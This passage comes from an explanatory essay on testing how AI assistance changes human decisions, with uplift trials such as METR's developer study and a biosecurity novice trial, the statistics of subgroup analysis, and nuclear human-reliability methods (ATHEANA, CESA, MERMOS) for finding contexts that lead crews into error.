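and the loss compared with their unaided 88% shrinks from 33 points to 1, without anyone having studied a doctor. The doctors might check the assistant less as it improves. But even if they caught only 5% of its remaining mistakes, the loss would be about 2 points.

When harm comes from wrong outputs that red teamers can find, fixing the model is often the best remedy. Joint tests would still help to set priorities, since a developer with a hundred known errors would want to know which ones doctors catch anyway. But red teamers will miss cases in which the output is acceptable and the person still goes wrong. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, many chatbot users received a relevant diagnosis but left it out of their answers, and a red teamer reading those conversations might have found nothing to flag.

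### METR's trial with software developers

Uplift studies include the people who use the AI. The best-known recent example is a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the trial. Sixteen experienced developers worked on large open-source projects they knew well, having contributed to them for five years on average.

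Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide, for nearly every task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude models from that period. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own working times.

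Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting that AI would cut the time by almost 40%.

The trial varied developers' access to AI and measured how long their work took, so it could detect a slowdown as readily as a speedup. The slowdown it found shows that asking people where AI hurts them is an unreliable way to find out. It doesn't establish that AI made their decisions worse, because a developer who works more slowly may still write good code.

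The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks developers were probably benefiting more than in early 2025, but says the new data don't reliably show how much.

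The study had problems because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble estimating how long each task had taken.

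METR believes that these problems hid some of the benefit, because the missing tasks and people were the ones developers expected AI to help most. Similarly, hospital doctors who like an assistant may refuse to have it switched off for their hardest patients, and the remaining cases would then make it look less useful, or more harmful, than it is. Testers could remedy this by choosing the cases themselves, and METR lists experiments with fixed tasks among its options.

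### A biosecurity trial

Safety researchers use the same design to ask whether AI could help an untrained person do something dangerous. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

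The researchers tried to keep the internet group, which served as the control, from using AI. They supplied the participants' laptops and blocked AI tools on both the laptops and the network. Only four of the 76 people in the group later admitted to using AI for the study, and excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions. Keeping AI out of a control group is getting harder because search engines now build it into their results, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out.

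The main outcome was whether a participant completed all of the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did. Chance could easily explain the difference. With only nine successes, the trial could have missed a sizable effect in either direction. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

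By contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it when all the work was on a computer. The choice of task matters a great deal. In these studies, researchers choose tasks that resemble the danger they have in mind, and they hope to detect a gain large enough to worry about.

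### Why uplift studies seldom look for losses

In a study of misuse, it is reassuring to find that AI makes people worse at the task, so researchers have little reason to investigate where it does so. Hong and colleagues' main statistical test was one-sided, meaning that it tested only whether the AI group did better. That suited their question, but it also meant that even a large loss could not have counted as statistically significant.

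Vaccaro and colleagues' proposed measure shows the same priority. They divide joint performance by the human-alone baseline to get an uplift ratio,

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

so that a ratio of 1 means no change. They suggest planning a study to detect the smallest ratio that would matter for safety, and give 5 as an example. The measure itself works perfectly well in the other direction. For the discharge assistant, U is 0.94 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.04, in the ordinary cases, and 0.55 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.63, in the misleading ones. A study designed to detect a ratio of 5 would have no reason to separate the two.

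Productivity researchers care about losses, as METR's first trial showed, but they usually want to know how AI affects the tasks people normally do. They therefore sample those tasks broadly and report an average. The discharge assistant's ratio across all of its cases is about 1.02, so the damage in the misleading 5% of cases doesn't show.

Some methodologists would like trials to do more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to decide in advance which harms they will report, including overreliance and loss of skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behavior instead of testing for a single effect. A detailed record of what people did with the AI's advice could suggest where to look for harm, but it would be a poor substitute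 for a test, because the AI may not have caused the mistakes people made while using it.

A reassuring result in one scenario doesn't carry over to others either. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that finding no uplift along one route to misuse doesn't rule out uplift along routes that nobody studied. The same is true of losses. Doctors who do well with the discharge assistant on chest pain may still do badly with it on confused elderly patients.

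### What randomization adds to a hunt

Evaluators who skipped the trials and only collected the wrong decisions doctors make with the discharge assistant would be misled, because most of those decisions come from situations in which the AI helps. For every 10,000 patients, doctors with the assistant make 795 errors, and 570 of those (72%) occur in the ordinary cases, where the assistant reduces errors.

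In the misleading cases, doctors make 45 errors per 100 patients with the assistant and 12 without it, so the assistant adds 33. Attributing all 45 to the assistant would overstate the harm by more than a third.

Random assignment deals with this. If a coin toss decides which doctors see the recommendation, the two groups will be similar on average in skill, tiredness and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. A difference in their decisions that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the recommendation. METR randomized tasks instead of people, so each developer worked under both conditions and differences in skill between developers mattered less. A hospital could randomize each doctor's cases in the same way, provided no doctor saw the same patient twice.

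Randomization makes a comparison fair whether the cases are easy or treacherous, but it doesn't determine which cases a trial includes. A trial that leaves out the treacherous ones can't show how AI affects decisions in them. Many trials also hold fixed the conditions that someone searching for harmful situations would want to vary. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving both groups the same interface apart from the AI features, which is sensible, since otherwise an improvement due to a better interface could be credited to the AI's advice. But a trial that uses only one interface can't show that another layout would have misled doctors.

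### Why subgroup results are weak evidence

Searching a finished trial's data for groups that AI harmed is a shortcut with two problems. The first is that a group can look harmed by chance. Suppose a trial is divided into 20 separate groups and AI has no effect in any of them. At the usual 5% significance threshold, one group on average will look affected, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. If a researcher checks all 20 and reports the worst result, chance has helped select it, so the harm will probably look smaller or disappear when someone tests it again.

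The other problem is precision. If half the cases in a trial are of one kind and half of another, each half gives an estimate of AI's effect from half the data. This doubles the variance, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the trial were repeated. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the estimate of the overall effect. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines* says that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample.

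The calculation assumes two equal groups and a difference as large as the overall effect. Harmful contexts may make up much less than half of the sample, which would make the harm harder to detect, but their effects may also be much larger. Once researchers know where to look, a loss of 33 points is far easier to detect than an average gain of 2.

In METR's first trial, AI assistance seemed to slow developers down more on tasks they knew well. That fits the idea that assistance does most harm where people already do well unaided, but Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data for firm conclusions about subsets. Researchers should treat the pattern as a lead and repeat the experiment with new tasks chosen to vary in familiarity.

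The same caution applies when a subgroup analysis finds nothing. A small trial can miss a large harm in a rare group, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* sensibly asks researchers to say which effects their experiments were too small to detect.

### Three kinds of study compared

Red teaming and randomized trials work better together. Red teamers could look for wrong or confusing outputs, and experimenters could then randomly assign doctors to decide on the same patients with or without those outputs, using the doctors without them as the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the AI does the task alone, which would help separate the model's errors from the effects of how people use its answers.

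Joint tests, such as the nurse experiment that used Joint Activity Testing, already come close to this kind of search. Their weak point is that somebody still has to think of the working conditions to test, such as a night shift, a missing note or an alarm that has already gone off twice.

| | Model red teaming | Uplift trials | Joint tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object tested | A model or AI agent | The effect of giving people AI | People and AI deciding together |
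| Choice of scenarios | Organizers choose the harm and attackers choose the prompts | Participants bring their own work, or researchers pick tasks that represent a job or a threat | Testers choose cases on which the AI does well, struggles and fails |
| Comparison group | Usually none, or another model | People without AI, by random assignment | People without AI on the same cases |
| Output | Bad replies and an attack success rate | An average effect with a range of uncertainty | A conditional effect for each kind of case |

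## How does ATHEANA search for situations that lead operators into error?

Nuclear risk analysts have a procedure for identifying the working conditions that joint tests leave testers to think up themselves. It is called A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored its development. NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* presented the full method in 2000. NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* added a simpler nine-step version and a new way of estimating probabilities in 2007.

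ATHEANA is a method of human reliability analysis, the part of nuclear risk analysis in which analysts identify how operators could fail and estimate how likely each failure is. Their estimates go into a larger model of the plant, which combines equipment failures and human errors into accident sequences and calculates the frequency of each.

### Why trained operators make serious errors

Reactor operators are highly trained, and written procedures cover most of what they do. After reviewing serious events in nuclear power and other industries, the NRC concluded that disasters caused by such people usually happen in unfamiliar situations that their training and procedures don't fit, rather than because someone skipped a step or overlooked a dial.

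At Three Mile Island in 1979, several pieces of equipment failed together, and the instruments made the crew think the reactor's cooling system was full of water. The crew therefore shut off the emergency pumps that were refilling it, and kept them off as the signs of trouble increased. In the crash of an Air Florida jet in Washington, ice on a pressure probe made the engines' thrust look higher than it was, and the pilots didn't add power as the plane climbed.

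The NRC found that accidents like these share some features. The plant or aircraft behaves in ways its designers didn't expect, and the crew doesn't understand why. The instruments may be misleading, and the procedures may not help.

Most of the mental habits that lead operators into error are good ones. In *Philosophy of ATHEANA*, Bley, Kolaczkowski and colleagues compare operators to physicians, who usually diagnose by matching symptoms to familiar patterns because reasoning from first principles would take too long. This usually works well, but it can mislead a physician who moves to a tropical country, where the same symptoms may suggest a different disease.

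Earlier methods focused on how likely an operator is to make an error when an accident unfolds as expected. Bley and colleagues think it more useful to ask how likely the plant is to get into a state in which error becomes very likely. Suppose an operator has to use controls on several separate panels. The layout is fine if the actions come minutes apart, but in a faster version of the same accident the operator would have to be in several places almost at once. An analyst who considers only the expected accident will miss this problem.

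ATHEANA is designed to find situations like this, which are called error-forcing contexts. Dawson (2007), in *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events*, warns that the name can mislead, because such a context doesn't usually make an error certain.

Simulator trainers support the premise, reporting that they can make operators fail by combining the right plant conditions with the right expectations. The accident record is weaker evidence than it appears, because analysts who study accidents don't see how often crews coped with equally confusing situations.

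### Steps 1 to 4: choosing an accident and an error

In step 1, the analysts turn a vague concern into a question about human performance. A manager might ask whether it is safe to train crews on an emergency procedure every three years instead of every year. The analysts would rephrase this to ask how much less reliable the crews would be when they had to use the procedure.

In step 2, the analysts limit the scope. For example, they may leave out larger leaks if small ones account for nearly all the risk in question.

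In step 3, the analysts describe an accident in detail, as the crew would experience it. One of NRC's recurring examples is a reactor that loses its feedwater. In this kind of reactor, water circulating through the core carries heat to steam generators, where the feedwater boils and takes the heat away. The main pumps supply the feedwater, and auxiliary pumps stand by in case they stop. If both sets fail, the operators have to cool the core directly by pumping cold water into the reactor circuit and letting hot water out through relief valves, which is called feed and bleed.

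The description covers the plant's state before the accident, the event that starts it, the timing of later failures and how the main readings change. It also records assumptions that analysts tend to leave unstated, for example that every instrument works and that equipment fails completely and all at once. The result is the nominal context, the course of events that analysts and operators expect.

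In step 4, the analysts define the error. "The operators fail to feed and bleed" may be too general, because a crew could fail by never starting, by controlling the flow badly or by stopping too soon. These are separate unsafe actions and may have different causes. Even how an operator stops a pump can matter. If the operator turns the switch to "off", the pump may restart automatically when the plant needs it, but if the operator locks the switch, the pump can't restart until someone unlocks it.

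Failing to start a safety system is an error of omission, and stopping it too soon is an error of commission. Earlier analysts mostly looked for omissions because they went through the emergency procedures and asked whether operators would carry out each instruction. That approach would miss what the crew did at Three Mile Island. Such errors continued despite the new procedures and training that followed the accident. Bley and colleagues cite a 1995 NRC report that identified 14 events in the previous 41 months in which safety systems had been wrongly bypassed or disabled.

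### Step 5: finding the crew's weaknesses

In step 5, the analysts look for anything about the plant, its procedures or its people that could make the unsafe action more likely. They start by dividing the accident into phases to find when the crew will be busiest and when a delay would do the most damage. In a large leak, the first events are over before the operators recognize what is happening. Within about three minutes, the crew has passed several decision points in its procedures.

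The analysts then work through 16 performance-shaping factors, which can help or hinder the people acting. The table gives one way each factor could become a weakness, in most cases based on NRC's examples.

| Performance-shaping factor | How it could become a weakness |
| --- | --- |
| Training and experience | The crew hasn't practiced this kind of accident for years |
| Procedures | A step is ambiguous or relies on memory |
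| Habits and informal rules | Operators ignore a gauge because it often sticks |
| Instruments | A light shows the state of a valve's control device, not of the valve itself |
| Time | The crew has barely enough time and other tasks to do |
| Complexity | People in different places must act in a particular order |
| Workload, pressure and stress | The crew has more work than it can handle |
| Crew dynamics | A slow, methodical crew faces a fast accident |
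| Staffing | Fewer people are available at night |
| Design of the controls | Labels on equipment outside the control room are in poor condition |
| Environment | Smoke, heat or radiation slows people down |
| Access to equipment | A power failure disables the controls |
| Special tools | A key or ladder is not where it should be |
| Communication | People have to talk through masks or over loud machinery |
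| Physical demands | Someone has to move heavy hoses |
| Diversions | Irrelevant alarms take up the crew's attention |

Usually only a few of these factors matter much for any one action, and analysts can add others. Most can also make an error less likely, as when operators have regularly practiced on a similar accident or have a clear procedure.

The analysts draw the procedures as flowcharts to find weaknesses in them. At each decision point, they note what the crew would do next, whether the crew could misread the situation, and how much harm a wrong decision would cause.

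Informal rules are harder to find, because nobody has written them down. NRC's examples include the belief that a good operator always acts before the automatic system does. This rule is usually harmless and may even save time, but it could lead an operator to intervene before understanding what has gone wrong. Operators also tend to interpret a new event as a recent, frequent or similar one. A crew that has always seen the same version of an accident in the simulator may expect the real one to follow the same course.

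Analysts learn about these habits from interviews and, where they can, by watching crews in a simulator. NRC's researchers did this when they studied pressurized thermal shock, in which sudden cooling can damage a reactor vessel. Some members of one crew noticed the conditions early, but the crew followed its procedures so methodically that it reached the relevant steps only after the danger had arisen. Some crews surprised their own trainers, which is a good reason not to rely on interviews alone.

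A weakness can be worth recording even if it doesn't matter in the nominal context. The methodical crew would have done well in a slower accident, and its caution would have protected it from other mistakes.

### Step 6: inventing deviations

In step 6, the most distinctive part of ATHEANA, the analysts look for deviation scenarios, which are plausible departures from the nominal context that could mislead or overload the crew. They borrow a technique from the chemical industry, where teams use a list of guide words to ask how each part of a plant's design might deviate and what would happen if it did.

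ATHEANA's analysts apply the guide words to the event that starts the accident and to what happens afterwards. NRC arranges the guide words in ten groups.

| Guide words | Example of a deviation |
| --- | --- |
| No, not | Emergency cooling doesn't start automatically as it should |
| More, greater, larger | The break in a pipe is bigger than expected |
| Less, smaller | The one working set of pumps delivers less water than expected |
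| Early, late, never | Pumps that should have failed at the start run until their room overheats |
| Quicker, slower | The reactor vessel loses pressure much more slowly than expected |
| Shorter, longer | The backup batteries run down sooner |
| Part of, partial | A stuck valve is only partly open |
| In addition, as well as | Unrelated equipment breaks down and sets off its own alarms |
| Reversed | A valve that was stuck open suddenly closes |
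| Repeated | A relief valve opens a second time |

Some of these deviations would make the crew's job easier, and many would make no difference, so as the analysts go through the words, they look for deviations that would expose one of the weaknesses from step 5.

ATHEANA also lists 14 characteristics that make a situation hard to detect, understand or respond to, drawing on research by David Woods, one of the engineers behind the nurse experiment, and others. One is the garden-path problem, in which strong early evidence points to a simple fault and the crew acts on it. That evidence is wrong, and the crew may not notice the better evidence that appears later until it is too late. The nurses misled by the red bar faced a static version of this problem.

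Masking occurs when another person or an automatic system hides important evidence or seems to explain it. For example, a controller might open a valve wider to make up for a leak. The water level then stays normal, so nobody suspects a leak until the valve is fully open.

In a late change of plan, something forces the crew to depart from a prepared plan near the end. The new version is untested and may have flaws, and people can become confused about the next step or lose sight of the overall situation.

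In a double bind, every option has a serious drawback. Feed and bleed can create one because it cools the core but releases reactor coolant into the containment building. Other characteristics on the list include missing information, unexpected side effects and problems that multiply faster than the crew can deal with them.

A separate checklist covers individual readings. Analysts ask, for instance, whether a change could be too small to notice, or whether a false reading could match what the crew expects.

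Finally, the analysts consider differences between crews. Some crews prepare for upcoming steps in the procedure, while others wait until they reach them. Nobody knows which crew will be on duty when an accident starts, so the analysts treat that as a matter of chance.

### From guide word to scenario

Suppose that in step 5 of ATHEANA, the analysts studying the feedwater accident noticed that the emergency procedure takes the crew forward one step at a time, with little direction to return to an earlier step if conditions change. This weakness hardly matters in the nominal context, because the auxiliary pumps fail at the start and the crew can see that it needs to begin feed and bleed when it reaches that step.

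The analysts now try the guide word "partial" and ask what would happen if the auxiliary pumps ran at reduced capacity for a while before failing. The crew would reach the same step with some water still flowing, decide that it didn't need to feed and bleed yet, and move on. Up to this point, the crew would have done nothing wrong. But when the pumps stopped, the crew would be well past that step or even in another procedure, and someone would have to remember to go back. The weakness is what would make the slow failure suggested by the guide word dangerous.

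In NRC's second, more detailed case, a steam valve sticks open and the reactor starts to cool dangerously fast. An operator has 30 minutes to get to the roof of the turbine building and close another valve by hand. The nominal context assumes good weather and a crew that calls this operator early.

The guide words "in addition" prompt the analysts to consider snow and ice, which are on the roof for about 25% of the year. The analysts also know that about 20% of crews wait for the relevant procedure before making the call. Waiting could use up 10 to 15 of the 30 minutes. Either problem alone reduces the time to spare, and together they could leave an operator hurrying across an icy roof with 15 minutes left. If whether a crew waits doesn't depend on the weather, both problems occur in 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%, of these accidents. NRC's example combines them in a single scenario for further study.

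Analysts can also try a scenario on a real crew in a simulator. Dawson describes an early trial in which a team of analysts devised two traps for a crew dealing with a leak. In the first, one pressure gauge was out for repair and the other had stuck at a misleading value. The crew shut off the emergency pumps too early, even though one operator suspected the gauge and said nothing. In the second, maintenance had disabled the alarm that should have told the crew that a water tank was empty. The crew was watching the tank's level anyway, and a supervisor realized that the alarm might not work. A trial with one crew can't show how often either trap would succeed, but it shows why analysts shouldn't assume a context is error-forcing just because it looks bad on paper.

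The search can easily produce too many scenarios. If one unsafe action could occur in 16 deviations, the analysts would need 17 probability estimates, including one for the nominal context. They discard deviations that are very unlikely or only mildly troublesome, and combine those that would affect the crew in similar ways. In step 7, they judge whether the crew would probably correct its mistake in time, and they discard most of the deviations in which it would.

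### Step 7: could the crew recover?

An unsafe action does no lasting harm if the crew reverses it soon enough. In step 7, the analysts work out how the crew could recover and how much time it would have. They consider what would alert the crew to its mistake and how compelling that signal would be. They also check whether extra people or tools would arrive in time.

Analysts can easily overestimate the chance that a crew will notice its mistake. The same context that caused the mistake may stop the crew from noticing it, and people find it hard to give up their first explanation of events. If a crew has already made several wrong decisions, it may have misunderstood the whole accident. The crew can also miss new alarms while everyone is busy with something else.

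A crew may even know what to do and still put it off. In the feedwater accident, the operators might hear that the repair team has almost fixed an auxiliary pump. Feed and bleed would release coolant into the containment building, so waiting a few more minutes for the pump could seem sensible. Competent operators could plausibly run out of time this way. An analyst would miss this possibility if they assumed that operators follow their procedures as soon as they understand the problem.

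If recovery looks very likely, the analysts can usually drop the deviation. NRC makes an exception when the deviation is about as common as the nominal context, because even a small chance of failing to recover could then add meaningfully to the risk. The nominal context always stays in the analysis, since it provides the basic estimate of risk.

### How the probabilities combine

The analysts need the probability of the error over all the contexts they have kept. Write S for the accident and a vertical bar for "given". Then

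P(failure | S) = sum over contexts i and unsafe actions j of P(context i | S) × P(action j | context i, S)

The analysts multiply each context's share of accidents by the probability of each unsafe action in it, and then add up the results. This is the same kind of weighted average as the discharge assistant's overall error rate. The experts' estimate for each action includes the chance that the crew fails to recover. Dawson explains that giving this chance its own term would require more detail than the experts can provide.

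In the NRC's first example, the feedwater accident follows the nominal context 90% of the time and a much harder deviation 10% of the time. The operators may never start feed and bleed, or may start it and stop too soon.

| Context | Share of accidents | Never starting | Stopping too soon | Contribution to failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00909 |
| Deviation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01100 |
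| Both | 1.0 | | | 0.02009 |

The crew fails about 2% of the time. The deviation accounts for only a tenth of the accidents but for 55% of the failures. An analyst who considered only the nominal context would have put the failure rate at about 1%. (Adding the two actions is legitimate here because a crew can't stop too soon if it never starts.)

The second example gives the result as a frequency per year. A reactor loses its main feedwater once in ten years, and the auxiliary pumps then fail once in 10,000 times. In the nominal context, the crew fails to feed and bleed with a probability of 0.005, so the frequency of the whole sequence is

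0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year

or once in 20 million years.

Now suppose that extra alarms and minor equipment failures distract the crew in half of these accidents, and that a quarter of crews are especially methodical. When a methodical crew meets the extra alarms, it is so slow that its probability of failure rises to 0.3. The frequency of this version is

0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 3.75 × 10⁻⁷ per year

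or about once in 2.7 million years. This is more than seven times the nominal figure, and an analyst who stopped at the nominal context would have overlooked it.

The combination of alarms and a slow crew occurs in an eighth of the accidents, so it adds more risk than the original estimate if its error probability is more than eight times the nominal one, which here means more than 4%. A fairly common deviation can therefore dominate the risk even if most crews respond to it correctly.

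NRC made up the numbers in both examples to illustrate the arithmetic, so they are not evidence that real plants have seven times as much risk as their analysts thought. That depends on whether a search can find contexts that are reasonably common and seriously misleading. NRC acknowledges that nobody can know this about a particular error without looking.

### Step 8: asking experts for the probabilities

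Plant staff can often use records to estimate how common a context is. They can count how many past shutdowns involved extra alarms, how many crews work slowly and how many days a year the roof is icy. They have no comparable records of how often crews fail in accidents that have hardly ever happened, so analysts ask experts to estimate the error probabilities.

The NRC recommends gathering three to six experts in one room. Operators should be among them if at all possible, and trainers are particularly useful because they have watched many crews in many situations. A facilitator, usually a risk analyst, runs the meeting.

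The facilitator starts by asking for evidence instead of a number, because operators know the plant well but rarely have to express what they know as a probability. The phrasing of a question also affects their answers. If asked how likely they are to fail to start a pump, operators will explain why they couldn't possibly fail, but they may answer very differently if the facilitator describes the readings on the panel and asks what they would do next.

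Once the group has agreed on a list of evidence, each expert describes how hard the action would be and why. To turn these descriptions into a probability of failure, the experts imagine many crews facing the same situation. "Likely" means that about five in ten crews would fail, "infrequently" means one in ten, "unlikely" means one in 100 and "extremely unlikely" means one in 1,000.

Each expert then gives the highest and lowest believable values for the error probability, followed by the most likely value and a rough shape for the curve between them. The extremes come first because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. In research that NRC cites, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, and about half of the ranges missed it. Experienced weather forecasters do much better, which NRC finds encouraging, but experts on rare reactor accidents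 may never get the feedback that forecasters get the next day.

The experts explain their curves to each other, revise them if they wish and agree on one for the group. Dawson reproduces an example in which four experts estimated the probability that a crew would fail to isolate a stuck-open steam valve within 30 minutes. They gave seven points on the curve, although the 2007 version requires only the extremes, the most likely value and a shape. The lowest point represents a good crew in the best circumstances, and the highest represents a poor crew in the worst.

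| Expert | Lowest (1st percentile) | Middle (50th) | 90th percentile | Highest (99th) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 8% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6% | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 3.3% | 60% | 80% |
| Group | 0.4% | 5% | 50% | 90% |

The middle estimates differ by a factor of four, which is reasonably close for such an unusual event. But the group's curve gives a one in ten chance that the crew would fail at least half the time. The 5% estimate is too uncertain to treat as a measurement, but it can help analysts decide which errors to worry about first.

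When the experts have finished, they compare their estimates for different actions and contexts. If they rated an easy action as more error-prone than a hard one, they go back and find out why.

In step 9, the analysts put the results into the plant's risk model. They can enter one combined probability for the error or add each context and unsafe action separately. The NRC recommends modeling errors of commission separately from errors of omission, because the two usually arise in different contexts and can affect later events differently.

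### When is the full search worth doing?

A full search takes a lot of time from skilled people. The NRC recommends a team that includes specialists in human reliability and plant risk, an operations trainer, a senior reactor operator and an expert on how heat and water move through the plant. The reliability and risk specialists can do much of the work and bring in the others at critical points. Even so, few plants would have the resources to study every possible error this way.

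The NRC therefore suggests starting with a simpler analysis and using ATHEANA where its results could change a decision. A planned change to the plant or its procedures may justify the effort, especially if the change could lead operators to take a harmful action. An update of the plant's risk model may also justify it, if there are resources for a closer look.

Analysts using ATHEANA choose which errors to study. If the simpler analysis already gives an error a probability above about 0.3, there is little point in searching for contexts that would raise it, because the probability could at most roughly triple. An error with an estimated probability of 0.001, however, could be hundreds of times more likely in some contexts.

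The best candidates are the errors to which the plant's total risk is most sensitive. Analysts can find them by raising each error's probability in the model and seeing how much the results change. They can raise the probabilities of several related errors together, in case the same context would affect them all. Errors that contribute most to the overall uncertainty are also good candidates.

These rules can only rank errors that are already in the model. If the model omits the possibility that operators will shut off working pumps, raising the other probabilities won't reveal it. Analysts still have to look for missing errors, as they do in step 4.

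## How else do nuclear analysts search, and do their methods predict what crews do?

Analysts can also look for missing errors by starting from an action instead of an accident. In the late 1990s, the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research center, developed a method called Commission Errors Search and Assessment (CESA) that does this. Analysts list the key actions that a plant's procedures call for in various accidents, then look for scenarios in which each action would be wrong but seem right.

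*Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018) contrasts the directions in which ATHEANA and CESA search. ATHEANA's analysts start with an accident, identify the systems the plant needs in that accident, and look for actions that could disable them. CESA's analysts start with an action, identify the important systems it affects, and look for accidents in which taking that action would do harm. The CESA analysts then describe each promising scenario in detail and estimate how likely the error is.

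The list would include stopping the emergency pumps. When a tube bursts in a steam generator, the crew eventually has to stop these pumps because they keep feeding the leak. A CESA analyst would therefore look for accidents, such as the one at Three Mile Island, in which the reactor is short of water but the readings resemble those at which a crew should stop the pumps.

Operators could do an almost unlimited number of wrong things, which helps explain why most risk models leave out errors of commission that make an accident worse. CESA's list makes the search finite and favors plausible errors, since crews know these actions and expect to need them. But an analyst who relies on the list will miss a harmful action that no procedure calls for. Reer, Dang and Hirschberg (2004), in *The CESA method and its application*, acknowledge that the search covers only some types of error.

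Their pilot study at a Swiss plant found plausible situations for such errors. They made preliminary probability estimates for four of them and concluded that these deserved careful consideration. For *A pilot study for errors of commission for a boiling water reactor*, Podofillini, Dang and colleagues (2013) interviewed staff at another Swiss plant and used ATHEANA's procedure for asking experts to estimate the probabilities. They found that the most important wrong actions contributed about as much risk as the most important failures to act. The comparison is rough because it rests on expert judgment, but it suggests that a model without wrong actions could omit a substantial part of the risk. By 2018, the institute had completed three pilots and planned a fourth.

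### Writing the story of a failure

The French utility Électricité de France uses a method called MERMOS, in which analysts write short accounts of how a crew could fail. In these accounts, the crew acts coherently on an understanding of the plant that no longer matches its actual state. Analysts often write several accounts of the same failure because different crews could reach it in different ways.

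For instance, a crew that has lost its feedwater might be close to restarting a pump. Everyone is concentrating on the pump, and two water gauges have stuck at a reassuring level. Nobody compares them with the third gauge until the steam generators are already dry.

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, points out that failure is certain within each MERMOS story. The analyst estimates only how likely the story's conditions are to occur together. If the stories don't overlap, then

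P(failure) = sum over stories k of P(all the conditions in story k)

Suppose the gauges stick in 1% of these accidents, the crew concentrates on the pump in half of those, and nobody compares the gauges in 40% of those cases. The story then adds 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2%, to the probability of failure. An ATHEANA analyst might treat the stuck gauges as the context and ask experts how often crews would fail in it, whereas the MERMOS analyst has to say what else would make them fail.

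This makes a story useful for prevention, because a plant can try to remove one of its conditions. The estimate is still subjective, because two analysts would probably think of different stories and give their conditions different probabilities. Électricité de France keeps a database of past analyses, so its analysts have existing stories to start from.

### Fourteen crews in a simulator

The NRC reported a large experiment that tested these methods against real crews. Fourteen crews of licensed operators, all from one plant, handled simulated accidents at the Halden research simulator in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts applied various methods to descriptions of the same accidents and produced 14 sets of predictions. The teams estimated how likely crews were to fail at each task and explained what would make it hard.

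The crews didn't know the scenarios in advance. The Halden staff analyzed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and a separate group of assessors reviewed the predictions before learning how the crews had done.

Dang, Forester and colleagues (*International HRA Empirical Study*, 2014) count nine actions in the first accident and four in the second. The first was a burst steam generator tube, through which reactor water leaks into the steam circuit. The second was the loss of feedwater that appears in ATHEANA's examples. Each accident had a standard version and a harder one. Simulator problems reduced the usable runs of the second accident to ten.

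The table shows how many crews failed at four of the tasks.

| Task | Clearer conditions | Harder conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator | At most 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Bring down the reactor's pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Close a leaking relief valve within five minutes | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators boil dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

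Radiation alarms normally reveal a burst tube. In the harder version, a steam line broke at the same time and the radiation readings failed. Most crews that succeeded noticed the rising water level in one steam generator and worked out the cause themselves, instead of diagnosing it through the procedure.

The relief valve provides the clearest comparison. The valve was leaking in both conditions, but its position indicator showed it as open for half the crews and closed for the other half. All seven crews with the correct indicator acted in time, and all seven with the misleading one failed to. If the indicator had made no difference, all seven failures would have fallen in the misled group by chance only about once in 3,400 times.

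In the harder feedwater accident, the crews were supposed to start feed and bleed when the water level fell below 12% in two of the three steam generators. Two gauges had stuck just above 12%, so a crew that followed this instruction literally would never have started. Many crews watched the levels but were too absorbed in restoring the feedwater to question the readings. Only three of the ten crews started in time, and only one of those had worked out that the gauges were wrong. The other two started because the reactor's pressure had risen.

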